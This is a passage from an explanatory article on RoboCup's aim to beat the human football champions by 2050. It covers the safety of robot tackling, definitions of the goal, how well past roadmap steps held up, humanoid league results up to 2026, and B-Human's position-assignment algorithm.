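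Referees could watch for such behaviour and punish it more severely, but Rossi and colleagues expect only limited results. A player can claim a dangerous tackle was an accident, the referee may punish an innocent tackle, and the advantage may be worth a card anyway. They also suggest that a robot could weigh the possible harm of each action against its benefit, and become more assertive when opponents play roughly. This would give it something like a human player's judgement, but someone would have to decide how much harm a goal is worth. People also judge aggression by a robot more severely than the same aggression by a person.

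The Middle Size League has tried to solve the problem by restricting the human player. Its 2022 rules allowed a team to replace one robot with a person, who was limited to walking pace. Olthuis and colleagues proposed relaxing that limit so that the person could get out of the way, adding gloves and headgear, and letting possession change between person and robot only through a pass or when the ball was rolling freely. These are sensible precautions for a first experiment, but they rule out tackling, so the game would not be played under FIFA's rules.

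Responsibility for injuries is also unsettled. The league's 2022 rule made the human player's team liable, although the robot may be at fault and the law differs between host countries. Rossi and colleagues want RoboCup to adopt common rules on liability and a complaints procedure. They doubt that design alone can make robots both safe and competitive, and think people may have to accept some risk of injury from robots.

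Footballers already accept the risk of injury from each other. Haddadin and colleagues proposed letting robots tackle as long as they injure people no more often than human opponents do. It would be hard to show beforehand that a robot team meets this standard, because measuring its injury rate would take many hours of full-contact play against people. Those people would have to volunteer before anyone knew how often the robots caused injuries.

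### From a strict definition to a loose one

RoboCup could define beating the champions in several ways. If any match that meets a strict definition also meets the looser ones, loosening the definition can't lower the probability of success. A forecaster could give the strictest definition a 5% chance of being met by 2050 and the loosest a 90% chance without contradiction.

Under the strictest version, eleven robots within agreed human limits would play the champions' first team for ninety minutes on a full-size pitch, with normal tackling and no more injuries than usual. They would have to win a series of matches against opponents who were playing to win. Of these conditions, only the number of players has a precedent. Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026), in *B-Human '26*, report demonstration matches with eleven humanoids a side. A forecaster using this version has to allow time for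 robots to master the game and move like people, and then more time to show that the robots are safe and persuade the champions to play.

A literal reading of the official sentence requires only one win and sets no limits on speed, strength or precision. Robots with mediocre tactics could then win by outrunning everyone, so a win could come earlier than under a stricter reading, if engineers can build such bodies and make them safe. The sentence also doesn't say how many times the robots may try, which matters a great deal. If they have a 10% chance of winning any one match and play the reigning champions every year for ten years, they have a 65% chance of winning at least once. They would have only about a 0.3% chance of winning a best-of-seven series without draws.

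A looser definition would also accept a win under rules that limit contact, such as a ban on challenging an opponent who has the ball. Older people already play a similar game called walking football. Such rules would remove most of the safety problem and make the champions much more likely to agree to play, so the date of a robot win would depend mainly on how well the robots play. Many fans would consider it a different sport, though.

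RoboCup has a shorter version of its ultimate goal, to "develop a robot soccer team which beats the human world champion team". This version doesn't mention humanoids or FIFA, so wheeled robots would qualify, as would a match on a smaller pitch with fewer players. A forecaster using it could ignore the difficulties of running on two legs. The Middle Size champions, who already play RoboCup's trustees every year, would be the natural candidates.

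The loosest version of the goal doesn't require the robots to win. In Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026), Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee and the lead author of the 2024 paper, described the 2050 goal as being for humanoids "to play against" the World Cup winners, although the interviewers described it in their introduction as defeating them. Under Rossi's wording, the robots could lose heavily and still meet the goal, and the match could take place in any year in which the champions agreed to play and could be insured.

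## The planned steps to 2050, checked against what happened

RoboCup's organisers planned steps towards the 2050 goal, and many of the planned dates have passed, so those steps can be checked now, although the goal itself can't be judged for another two decades. Each step is a small forecast by people who knew the robots well, made before anyone knew the outcome. The steps are therefore a fairer test than the examples of aviation and chess, which the founders chose when their outcomes were already known.

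The founders' first subgoal was to have teams that play "reasonably well" under modified rules. It can't be checked against what happened, because RoboCup gave no year for it and didn't define "reasonably well". Depending on the standard used, teams may have met it in Nagoya in 1997 or may still not have met it.

### Early plans for wheels and legs

In 2002 Burkhard and colleagues asked what reaching the goal would require. *Road Map for Middle-Size League*, a set of slides by Bonarini apparently from the same year, sorted the wheeled league's aims into three periods. Within five to ten years its robots would play 40-minute matches with an ordinary black-and-white ball in natural light. Within ten to twenty they would play outdoors, without electronic communication, and understand a human referee's signals. Moving the technology to humanoids would take twenty to forty years. Bonarini added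 that everyone had almost the same ideas and "the same timing".

The timing was much too optimistic. When the league's technical committee wrote RoboCup's *Middle Size Robot League Roadmap for Rules and Regulations* (2025), the robots still played on carpet with a yellow ball. The committee had several times made playing with other balls a technical challenge, but gave up because no team succeeded. It now thought that machine learning had made the task feasible. The robots also still used Wi-Fi, because the committee didn't want to take away wheels or radio until the robots could play an attractive, even game against people.

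Humanoids started from a much lower level. At their first tournament, in 2002, they balanced on one leg and took penalties, and many were attached to cables or remotely controlled. In October 2003, RoboCup's executive committee met in Blaubeuren, Germany, to plan the next steps for every league. Burkhard, Asada and colleagues report that humanoids were to attempt passing and balancing challenges in 2004, play one against one in 2005 and play two against two in 2007. In a questionnaire for the same meeting, participants expected robust hardware for outdoor pitches to take 15 to 30 years.

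Humanoid robots progressed faster than planned. *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues, 2015) reports that two against two became the main tournament for small robots in 2005, and that teams of three followed in 2008. But the rules were looser then. Team Osaka won in 2005 with a robot whose camera saw in all directions at once, and RoboCup soon banned such cameras because humans can't see that way.

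The Blaubeuren meeting also concluded that the Small Size and Middle Size Leagues should merge by 2006. They never did.

### A step every five years

In 2013 RoboCup's trustees complained that the leagues were making only incremental improvements instead of aiming for 2050. In 2014 the Humanoid League's technical committee drew up the *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap*, which sets out large changes every five years and is the most detailed timetable anyone has written for the goal.

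| Year | Minimum robot height | Field length | Players a side | Minutes per half | Other changes and challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 cm | 10 m | 4 | 10 | Artificial turf, white goals, full-size ball |
| 2020 | 60 cm | 20 m | 6 | 20 | One size class, running |
| 2025 | 80 cm | 30 m | 6 | 25 | Jumping, heading |
| 2030 | 100 cm | 50 m | 8 | 30 | Games against amateurs |
| 2035 | 120 cm | 70 m | 8 | 35 | Games against junior champions |
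| 2040 | 140 cm | 90–120 m | 11 | 45 | Outdoors on grass, all games against people |

The last row leaves ten years of full-scale football before 2050. Some of the challenges are half jokes. A robot should outrun the president of RoboCup in 2030 and an Olympic champion in 2040. A robot that beat an Olympic champion would probably be too fast to count as human-like under the restrictions described above.

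In 2015, Gerndt and colleagues expected seven to twelve generations of robots before the match with the champions, because a new design takes three to five years to develop and mature. At that rate, five to eight generations remain after 2026.

RoboCup made the first changes on time in 2015, when it laid artificial turf, painted the goals white and introduced a mostly white ball. The smallest robots got a size 1 ball, the smallest official size, instead of the planned size 5. The field stayed 9 metres long until 2019, when the largest robots moved to one of 14 by 9 metres. *The RoboCup Humanoid League on the Road to 2050* (Paetzel and Hofer, 2019) reports that the smaller robots also scored goals in natural light that year.

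The plan to make robots taller went worst. The Humanoid League had three size classes, KidSize, TeenSize and AdultSize. TeenSize was meant to help teams move up to AdultSize, but its robots got shorter. Five TeenSize teams had robots taller than 90 centimetres in 2017, and only one did in 2018. By 2019 every TeenSize team that qualified had a robot of 80 to 90 centimetres, small enough for KidSize. These figures come from RoboCup's *Roadmap from 2020 to 2050* (2020), a draft meant to replace the 2014 schedule. Tall robots cost more and break more easily when they fall, so teams stayed close to the minimum height.

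### Triggers instead of dates

The technical committee gave two main reasons for dropping the schedule. Research advances through breakthroughs, which don't arrive every five years, and some steps had become impractical. For instance, abolishing KidSize in 2020 made little sense when that class had more applicants in 2019 than the other two combined.

The new draft tied most long-term changes to what the robots could do. A field would grow once robots could cross its length in 20 seconds and kick the ball half that distance. The 14-metre AdultSize field would grow to 21 metres once robots could move at 0.7 metres per second and kick the ball 7 metres. At least three teams had to meet these requirements, so a single team couldn't force a change on the others.

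The last enlargement, from 65 metres to a full-size pitch of 105, requires a speed of only 3.25 metres per second (11.7 kilometres per hour), which many amateur joggers can reach. Robots could therefore qualify for a full-size pitch and eleven players a side while still being far too slow for professional football.

The plan enlarges the field five times, from 14 metres to full size, and RoboCup promised two years' notice of each enlargement. If the notice periods can't overlap, the enlargements will take at least ten years, however good the robots are.

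The committee planned to lengthen matches according to how long a robot plays without help from its human handler, which it called the "Don't Mess Up Period". The halves would get longer once the average period exceeded 50% of a half. An average above 5 minutes would extend 10-minute halves to 15, and an average above 15 minutes would extend 30-minute halves to 45.

The condition for introducing the offside rule was less well thought out. Robots would have to know their own and their opponents' positions to within a fiftieth of the field's length. That is 18 centimetres on a 9-metre field but 2.1 metres on a full-size one, where many offside decisions depend on much smaller distances.

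Triggers are better than dates for running a league, and they give an observer something definite to measure. But most steps in the new plan have no date, so they can't be late, and the plan forecasts almost nothing. The few dated changes soon slipped. RoboCup wanted all robots to take up their starting positions by themselves from 2020, but the pandemic kept two tournaments in a row from being held in person. According to RoboCup's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022), the change first took effect in 2022. An open competition with fewer restrictions on hardware, also due in 2020, was still in preparation.

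### The 2026 reform

On 20 July 2025 the trustees announced a bigger change than any of these. The Standard Platform League and the KidSize class would merge by 2026, and 2027 would be the last year of international competition for the Small Size, Middle Size and simulation football leagues (RoboCup, 2025). The merger eventually included the whole Humanoid League, and RoboCup invited teams to the new league's first tournament, in Incheon, South Korea (*Humanoid Soccer League*, 2026).

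Alessandra Rossi, the trustee, explained the reasons to Robohub. Reaching the 2050 goal required a stronger focus on humanoids, and both robot hardware and large language models had advanced a great deal within a year. RoboCup had also formed partnerships with the humanoid makers Unitree, Fourier and Booster. Rossi didn't want to make everyone use the same model, as the Standard Platform League had, because the best robot of one year may be out of date a year or two later. The new league therefore accepts both commercial and home-built machines. Its technical committee added in RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* that a single set of rules makes different approaches easier to compare.

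The same newsletter set numerical limits for what counts as "humanoid". Legs must make up 35% to 70% of a robot's height and the head 10% to 30%, while the arm span must be 80% to 120% of the height. Cameras must have a field of view of less than 180 degrees, and lidar remains forbidden. These limits do not cover speed or strength.

RoboCup's *Newsletter #2* set out the three divisions:

| Division | Maximum height | Maximum weight | Maximum players a side | Field length | Ball |
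|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 110 cm | 15 kg | 4 or 7 | 9 m | Mini |
| Middle | 125 cm | 25 kg | 3 or 5 | 9–14 m | Size 3 or 4 |
| Large | 190 cm | 80 kg | 3 or 5 | 14–22 m | Size 5 |

The upper limits make the league's matches sound a little bigger than they are. If either team prefers the smaller number of players, both normally have to use it, and B-Human, the team from Bremen, describes most matches in 2026 as three against three. In January, RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) said the 22-metre field was unlikely to be used that year.

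Interest in larger robots has grown, though. RoboCup's *Results 2026* (2026) lists 22 teams in the Large Division, 18 in the Small and 16 in the Middle. In 2019, a shortage of teams with large robots was one reason the 2014 schedule had failed. The comparison isn't exact, because smaller robots may enter the Large Division and some teams entered more than one division. But teams can now buy or borrow a robot that would once have taken them years to build.

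Most of the next steps have no date. RoboCup intends to keep raising the Small Division's limits until only two divisions remain, one for robots that could play with children up to age ten and one for robots that could play with teenagers and adults. It will probably also make the larger team sizes compulsory "in the next years". The firmest date is 2028, when all the physical robots in RoboCup's main football competitions are due to have legs. Rossi said that the merged league would write its own new roadmap.

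### Twenty-one steps scored

The plans contain 21 steps with a clear date, a checkable criterion and a known outcome. Where the planners gave a range of years, the table uses the last one. It counts Bonarini's periods from 2002. "Open" means the step had not happened by the year shown.

| Step | Planned | Reached | Result | Sources for plan and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing and balancing challenges | 2004 | 2004 | On time | Burkhard, Asada and colleagues; Gerndt and colleagues |
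| Small and Middle Size Leagues merge | 2006 | Never | Missed | Burkhard, Asada and colleagues; RoboCup, 2025 |
| Humanoids play two a side | 2007 | 2005 | 2 years early | Burkhard, Asada and colleagues; Gerndt and colleagues |
| Middle Size: black-and-white ball | 2012 | Open in 2025 | Late | Bonarini; RoboCup, 2025 |
| Middle Size: outdoor field | 2022 | Open in 2025 | Late | Bonarini; RoboCup, 2025 |
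| Middle Size: no electronic communication | 2022 | Open in 2025 | Late | Bonarini; RoboCup, 2025 |
| Artificial turf and white goals | 2015 | 2015 | On time | RoboCup, 2014; RoboCup, 2022 |
| Humanoid field of 10 m | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years late | RoboCup, 2014; RoboCup, 2022 |
| Humanoid field of 20 m | 2020 | Allowed in 2026, use unlikely | Late | RoboCup, 2014; RoboCup, 2026 |
| Six players a side | 2020 | 2026, Small Division | 6 years late | RoboCup, 2014; RoboCup, 2026 |
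| Minimum height of 60 cm | 2020 | Open in 2026 | Late | RoboCup, 2014; RoboCup |
| Halves of 20 minutes | 2020 | Open in 2022 | Late | RoboCup, 2014; RoboCup, 2022 |
| One size class | 2020 | Open in 2026 | Late | RoboCup, 2014; RoboCup, 2026 |
| Running | 2020 | Open in January 2026 | Late | RoboCup, 2014; Robohub |
| All robots take up positions unaided | 2020 | 2022 | 2 years late | RoboCup, 2020; RoboCup, 2022 |
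| Humanoid field of 30 m | 2025 | Open in 2026 | Late | RoboCup, 2014; RoboCup |
| Minimum height of 80 cm | 2025 | Open in 2026 | Late | RoboCup, 2014; RoboCup |
| Jumping challenge | 2025 | 2019 at the latest | At least 6 years early | RoboCup, 2014; RoboCup, 2020 |
| Standard Platform League and KidSize merge | 2026 | 2026 | On time | RoboCup, 2025; RoboCup, 2026 |
| Humanoids play human amateurs | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years early | RoboCup, 2014; Robohub |
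| Eleven humanoids a side | 2040 | 2026, demonstration | 14 years early | RoboCup, 2014; Hasselbring and colleagues |

Another twenty steps were too vague to score. One is the founders' first subgoal, twelve come from Bonarini's slides, including "robust robots" and "really entertaining tournaments", and seven come from the 2003 meeting, which planned to deal with "cognitive issues" by 2010. This count leaves out challenges in the 2014 roadmap, such as top speed and recovering from a push, for which RoboCup set no pass mark.

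Four of the 21 steps came early, three on time and fourteen late or not at all. This count slightly overstates progress, because the last two steps in the table were planned for 2030 or 2040 and could be included only if they came early. Of the 19 steps due by 2026, two came early, three on time and fourteen late or not at all.

Whether a step happened on schedule depended heavily on how far ahead it was planned. The planners announced all three steps that happened on schedule roughly a year or less ahead, and could make each happen by their own decision. Of the twelve due steps they planned at least five years ahead, eleven were late. The exception was the jumping challenge, which only required RoboCup to set the task, even if the robots did it badly.

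This poor record is a reason to doubt that a 24-year plan will hold. It is weaker evidence about the robots themselves, because many of the late steps depended on money and floor space. Few teams have room to practise on a large field, and most can't afford to build eleven robots. The steps are also related, since a league that keeps its robots small will miss every height target, so those two failures count as little more than one.

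Running, planned for 2020, is the clearest technical failure. That year RoboCup wrote that the league's robots were "unable to run", and it repeated the sentence in 2022. The committee doubted that such robots ever would, because their motors were too weak for their weight and the shock of landing would damage the gears. Better machines have since solved much of this problem. In January 2026 Rossi described some of the new commercial robots as walking "almost to the point of running".

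RoboCup reached the steps planned for 2030 and 2040 years early, but less fully than it appears from the table. It had planned "competitive games" against amateurs for 2030, on a 50-metre field with eight players a side. In 2025 the adult-size champions lost to a human team that included Rossi. The eleven-a-side demonstration met one condition of the 2040 step, which also calls for a full-size grass pitch and human opponents.

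### The power to move the steps

RoboCup's organisers set the steps and also write the rules, so they can make a plan succeed or abandon it before it fails. For example, they met the 2015 target for artificial turf by laying the turf themselves. The first draft of the plan that replaced the 2014 schedule is dated June 2019, about a year before the schedule's 2020 changes were due. RoboCup's trustees can also end a league's competition before its plan is complete. The Middle Size League's committee finished a roadmap on 29 June 2025 that planned changes up to 2029. Three weeks later, the trustees announced that the league's international competition would end in 2027. The Small Size League's committees learned of the new direction only during that summer's tournament, according to RoboCup's *Major Updates Regarding the Future of the Small Size League*.

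RoboCup defends yearly revision as a way to keep teams working on realistic problems, and there is good evidence that it does. Once the organisers removed the coloured goals and balls, simple colour detection stopped working, and many teams turned to deep learning. Artificial turf made walking harder and kicks shorter, and prompted new hardware. Sticking to the 2014 schedule would have done less good, because a 60-centimetre minimum height in 2020 would have excluded many of the smaller robots, and with them a good part of the league's newcomers.

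The organisers also don't seem to have used their power to make themselves look good. Fourteen of the 19 steps due so far are late, and fewer would be if they had done so. Most of their changes made the game harder for the robots, and they explained in writing why they gave up the schedule.

Field length is still an unreliable basis for forecasts, because it partly reflects what the organisers and teams could afford. The humanoids' largest field was 9 metres long in 2014 and 22 metres in the 2026 rules. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach 105 metres in about 2047. If it grows by the same number of metres each year, that will take until about 2103. If the 2026 field were 14 metres long, as RoboCup had expected, constant percentage growth since 2014 would put the date at 2081.

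Goals are no better as a measure. Gerndt and colleagues expected scores to rise as robots improved and to drop when the rules became harder, but found only a weak connection. For example, the average number of goals rose slightly when KidSize moved to a larger field in 2014.

A forecaster would learn more from tests that stay the same when the rules change. In its 2020 draft, RoboCup proposed recording each robot's top speed over five seconds, the distance and accuracy of its kicks, and how long it plays without help. The committee warned that this would take new software and many hours of video checking, and planned to introduce the measurements gradually. The Humanoid Soccer League has since announced fitness tests to monitor its progress. Teams that fail them can still play. If the league repeats the same tests every year and publishes the results, the next roadmap will be much easier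 to check than the last.

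## Matches between robots: what league play shows

Match results are the longest record of how well humanoids play football, until RoboCup's fitness tests have run for several years. The record starts in 2002 in Fukuoka, Japan, where humanoids balanced and took penalties. RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls these "very limited challenges rather than a full soccer game". In 2026, teams of three or five humanoids played 20-minute matches autonomously, and two teams of eleven met for the first time.

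### From penalties to three a side

Small robots were the first to play proper matches, on tiny fields. *RoboCupSoccer Humanoid League Rules and Setup* (2006) set the KidSize field at 4.5 by 3 metres, about the floor area of a bedroom, and the TeenSize field at 6 by 4 metres.

The largest robots took longer to get that far. Until 2016 they took turns at dribbling and shooting. They began to play one against one in 2017 and two against two in 2019, and the games were slow. RoboCup wanted to see a speed of 0.7 metres per second before enlarging their field, and even that is only about half a person's strolling pace.

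By 2024 the best team was well past that speed. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) entered two robots called ARTEMIS, built in its own laboratory. Each stood 1.42 metres tall, weighed 39 kilograms and could walk at up to 2.1 metres per second. They scored 45 goals in six official 20-minute matches, or one every 2 minutes 40 seconds, and won the final 6–1, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Engineers Become 6-Time RoboCup Soccer World Champions* (2024). *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) credits light parts, powerful motors and a foot that let the robot kick hard without breaking its stride. But only five teams took part, and the opposition was weak enough that in an unofficial game one ARTEMIS fell, broke both arms and still won 3–0.

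Hephaestus, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the title in 2025 with a commercially available robot, the Booster T1. It beat China Agricultural University's team, Mountain & Sea, 5–3 in a three-a-side final, after winning earlier matches by as much as 16–0, according to Global Times' *Chinese teams make historic breakthrough at RoboCup Humanoid League* (2025). (A separate final between teams from the same two universities, held in Beijing that June, also ended 5–3.) The Australian team rUNSWift reached the semi-finals after a week's practice with the T1, according to *rUNSWift Team Description* (2026), but UT Austin (2026) counts only four teams in the 2025 competition, which makes that result less impressive.

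A year later, 22 teams entered the new Large Division. Hephaestus and Mountain & Sea met in the final again, and Tsinghua University (2026) reports that the score was 1–1 at half-time before Hephaestus won 6–2.

| Competition | Players a side | Field | Winners' robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuoka, 2002 | None | None | Various prototypes | Challenges only |
| Adult-size, 2017 | 1 | 9 m long | Home-built | University of Bonn won |
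| Adult-size, 2024 | 2 | 14 × 9 m | ARTEMIS, home-built, 1.42 m | Final 6–1 |
| Adult-size, 2025 | 3 | 14 × 9 m | Booster T1, 1.18 m | Final 5–3 |
| Large Division, 2026 | 3 | Probably 14 × 9 m | Booster T1, 1.18 m | Final 6–2 |
| Middle Division, 2026 | 3 or 5 | 9 × 6 m or 14 × 9 m | Booster K1, 0.95 m | Final 6–0 |
| Demonstration, 2026 | 11 | At most 22 × 14 m | Booster K1, 0.95 m | 4–0 |

Teams and fields have grown, but the champions' robots have not. The T1 is 24 centimetres shorter than ARTEMIS, the robot UCLA won with in 2024, based on the height given in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025). UCLA was not among the 22 teams in 2026, so nobody knows whether the 2026 champions would have beaten UCLA's 2024 team.

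### Teams that buy their robots

At RoboCup 2026, 38 teams used robots from Booster Robotics, a Beijing company, up from five the year before, according to *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* (Liu and Wei, 2026). That was between 61% and 78% of teams, depending on which total is used. Booster Robotics (2026) counts 59 teams, the Leipzig University of Applied Sciences (HTWK Leipzig) counts 62, and RoboCup's results contain 49 different team names. Booster's robots won all three divisions.

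RoboCup encouraged the change. The RoboCup Federation's *RoboCup Humanoid Robot Program Update* describes agreements that let existing football teams order robots directly from Booster and its rival Unitree. This brought in teams that could not have built a competitive humanoid. After more than a decade away, Singapore Polytechnic's Robo-Erectus returned with two T1s straight from the factory and a plan to borrow a third from Booster (Acosta, Pranggonoh and colleagues, *Team Description Paper*, 2026). PCMS-HRG, apparently the team of Macau's Pui Ching Middle School, reached the Large Division quarter-finals and lost by one goal.

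Home-built robots fared worse. ALICE 4, built by the South Korean team HERoEHS, was the tallest and heaviest robot in Incheon at 1.60 metres and 48 kilograms, according to Robohub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026). HERoEHS was runner-up in 2023 but finished 17th in 2026, without scoring in three of its four matches. However, it won the award for best customised humanoid.

Jens Wagner, who supervises the Leipzig team, said that its progress over a few months with Booster was "equivalent to several years' worth of work" (HTWK Leipzig, *Robot football*, 2026). The team is close to Booster, which makes the robots, and the first author of the team's 2026 paper lists the company as his employer (Tilgner, Seering and colleagues, *HTWK Robots*, 2026). But the team's results support Wagner's claim. It received its first Booster robots in April 2025 and won the KidSize final 11–0 that July. The leader of Mountain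 & Sea told Global Times that the K1, Booster's smaller model, moved three to five times faster than some rivals' robots.

That jump is a poor guide to future progress, because a team can replace a slow home-built robot with a good bought one only once. After that, its play improves only as fast as its software and the robots on sale. Those robots are still improving, and in August 2026 Leipzig's team also used a larger model, the T2, which can run at more than 3 metres per second. Progress in league football now depends partly on how fast a few companies improve robots they sell mainly for other purposes.

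Buying robots hasn't made every contest equal either. In the Small Division, the scores partly reflected who had the newest machine. The runners-up, the Hamburg Bit-Bots, played with robots borrowed from another Chinese company, High Torque, which supplied a working kick the day before the team flew out. According to Hamburg Bit-Bots' *World Cup in Incheon* (2026), four teams brought much more powerful models than they had registered. Hamburg won two matches against such robots and lost two, including the final, 6–3.

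### B-Human's year

The Middle Division is a better test of software, because every team there used the same robot, the K1. B-Human, which Bremen's university runs jointly with the AI research institute DFKI, won all 24 of its Middle Division matches in 2026. Hasselbring and colleagues list the scores, which add up as follows:

| Competition | Matches | Goals for | Goals against |
|---|---|---|---|
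| German Open, March | 7 | 67 | 2 |
| RoboCup, July | 8 | 73 | 3 |
| RoboCup Asia-Pacific Beijing Masters, August | 5 | 64 | 2 |
| World Humanoid Robot Games, August | 4 | 79 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 283 | 12 |

The scores from March and July probably understate B-Human's lead. Several matches in those competitions ended with a margin of exactly ten goals and none with a larger one, which suggests that referees stopped play at that point. In Beijing, where matches evidently had no such limit, B-Human won one semi-final 24–0.

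Hasselbring and colleagues also report 1.24 goals a minute at RoboCup. At that rate the 73 goals would have taken 59 minutes, but eight full matches last 160 minutes. Even if three matches ended early with a ten-goal lead, the other five should have lasted 100 minutes, so the figure probably leaves out stoppages. Over eight full matches, B-Human scored about 0.46 goals a minute, not far above UCLA's 0.38 in 2024 with two robots.

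Since the hardware was the same, software must explain most of the gap. Many teams relied on Booster's movements, while B-Human trained its own running, kicking and standing up. DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* describes this as the decisive advantage. The rUNSWift team found that robots running Booster's sample code could walk but not kick well enough, and that they barely cooperated. The HULKs, another German team, started from Booster's walking controller, according to their *Team Description Paper* (2026). They lost 10–0 to B-Human in March and finished 14th of 16 in Incheon.

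Hasselbring and colleagues name a second cause, the passing and positioning software that B-Human had developed over many years for the small Nao robot. The results don't show how much each cause contributed. To find out, someone would have to run matches using B-Human's team software with Booster's standard movements, and then the reverse.

Broken robots also affect scores. B-Human first beat HTWK Robots, the Leipzig team, 11–1, but Leipzig had only two working robots that day, according to HTWK Robots' *Erstes Spiel, erste Lektion* (2026). B-Human won the rematch in the final of the same tournament 6–1. Its perfect record covers only its K1 team. The same week, a B-Human team of larger T1s lost 3–1 to Leipzig's K1s, and one T1 was out of action after a duel, according to HTWK Robots' *David vs. Goliath* (2026).

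### Eleven against eleven

On 5 July 2026, after the official competition in Incheon, B-Human and HTWK Robots played the first match between two teams of eleven humanoids. B-Human won 4–0. Only the number of players matched a full-size game, although the RoboCup Federation announced "a full 11 vs. 11 full-sized soccer game" on "a real field".

Each K1 stood about 95 centimetres tall and weighed 19.5 kilograms, according to Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026). RoboCup's rules put robots of this size in the Middle Division and allow twice that height in the Large Division. The robots played on the largest of the league's three field layouts, which measures at most 22 by 14 metres, or 308 square metres. A standard football pitch measures 105 by 68 metres, or 7,140 square metres, which is about 23 times as large. Scaled down in proportion to the robots' height,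 that pitch would still cover about 2,000 square metres, more than six times the area they played on.

RoboCup's description is fairer if one measures the field by the time it takes to run its length. A robot at B-Human's top speed of 2 metres per second needs 11 seconds, while a footballer running at 8 metres per second needs 13 seconds on a full-size pitch. The match was also an advance in team size. Software players in the Simulation League have played eleven a side for decades, but physical humanoids had previously reached only seven a side, with Naos. The regular matches in Incheon had only three or five robots a side.

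Reports disagree about how long the match lasted. DFKI, whose researchers helped run the winning team, says it lasted one half but doesn't give the minutes. B-Human's regular matches usually lasted 20 minutes, so one half would be about ten. Electronics For You gives 45 minutes, half of a human match, but it also confuses the score with that of the official final. The organisers could have chosen a different length for a demonstration, but ten minutes is much more likely than 45.

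The match was probably possible because teams could buy their robots. HTWK Leipzig took only four Booster robots to South Korea, so its team must have borrowed at least seven more. When every team built its own robots, borrowing seven suitable ones would have been impossible.

In Beijing that August, B-Human played a second eleven-a-side demonstration, against HTWhIRLK, evidently a combination of HTWK Robots and the Amsterdam team whIRLwind. The regular five-a-side matches there also used the 22-metre field, which RoboCup had thought unlikely to be used in Incheon. According to DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026), the extra space suited the robots' speed and made the games faster.

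### How eleven robots agree on their places

Each robot on a B-Human team works out where every field player should go and then takes its own place in that plan, with no central computer directing the team. The method works only if all the robots arrive at the same plan, so most of it is designed to keep their calculations identical.

Teammates start by sharing their positions. A robot works out where it is from the lines on the field, and B-Human estimates that the error is usually under 10 centimetres, though it hasn't measured this systematically. The robot then sends its position, its destination and what it knows about the ball to its teammates by Wi-Fi. RoboCup allows each team 12,000 messages a match. For eleven robots playing for 20 minutes, that is a little under one message per robot per second, and a robot running at full speed can cover 2 metres between messages.

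The robots next choose a tactic by vote. A tactic is a list of places on the field, and B-Human names its tactics as human coaches do, so "112" has one defender, one midfielder and two forwards. Each robot includes its vote in its messages, basing it mainly on how far up the field the ball has been and how many teammates are available. The majority wins, and if there is a tie, the vote of the player with the lower shirt number counts.

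Then each robot assigns players to places. The goalkeeper's place is fixed, which leaves ten field players for ten places. The robot chooses the assignment that makes the longest run as short as possible, because a formation isn't complete until the last player arrives. If assignments tie, it compares their second-longest runs, then their third-longest, and so on. Each robot uses the position it last sent out as its own, even if it has a newer estimate, because its teammates have only the old position and using the new one could lead it to a different plan.

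Suppose players 2, 3 and 4 have to fill places on the left, in the centre and on the right, and these are their distances in metres:

| Player | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Three players can fill three places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways:

| Left, centre, right | Runs (m) | Total | Longest run | Total of ranked costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
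| 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 3 | 12 | 5 | 28 |
| 3, 2, 4 | 1, 7, 3 | 11 | 7 | 69 |
| 2, 4, 3 | 4, 2, 8 | 14 | 8 | 138 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 21 | 8 | 224 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 9 | 12 | 9 | 259 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 6, 5, 9 | 20 | 9 | 304 |

The option with the shortest total distance, 11 metres, would make player 2 run 7 metres while player 3 hardly moved. B-Human's rule picks the first row, where the total is 12 metres but no player runs more than 5.

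B-Human used to find the best assignment of players to places by checking every possible one. That was fast enough for the six field players of the Nao league, who can fill six places in 720 ways. Ten players can fill ten places in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and checking them all took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The robots repeat the calculation 60 times a second, so each one must take less than 17 milliseconds. The old method took about nine times that long, not counting the robots' other work.

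The replacement is the Hungarian method, published in 1955, which finds the assignment with the lowest total without listing every possibility. With plain distances, it would choose the wrong row in the example, the one that adds up to 11. B-Human therefore follows earlier work from the Simulation League and replaces each distance with a weight based on its rank. The shortest distance gets a weight of 1, and the weight doubles with each longer distance, to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each weight is greater than all the smaller ones combined, so avoiding one long run always outweighs any saving on shorter ones. In the example, the row with runs of 4, 5 and 3 metres now has the lowest total, 8 + 16 + 4 = 28.

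With these costs the table becomes:

| Player | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | 128 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 4 |

The method subtracts the lowest number in each row from that row, then does the same for each column. This lowers the total of every possible assignment by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Zeros now mark the best choices, but players 2 and 3 both have their only zero on the left. The method adjusts the table again, by the smallest amount that gives one of them another zero. That amount is 15, and it gives player 3 a zero in the centre. Player 2 can now go left, player 3 to the centre and player 4 right, all on zeros, so the search is over. The amounts subtracted, 8 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 15, add up to 28 again.

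The new method's computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of players rather than with the number of possible assignments. For ten players, Hasselbring and colleagues found it about 7,000 times faster, so it takes well under a millisecond.

One robot leaves its position to play the ball, normally the one with the shortest estimated time to get behind it. Each B-Human robot calculates separately which robot should go, so they can disagree. The team has tuned the software so that two robots sometimes chase the ball, because that is better than none doing so.

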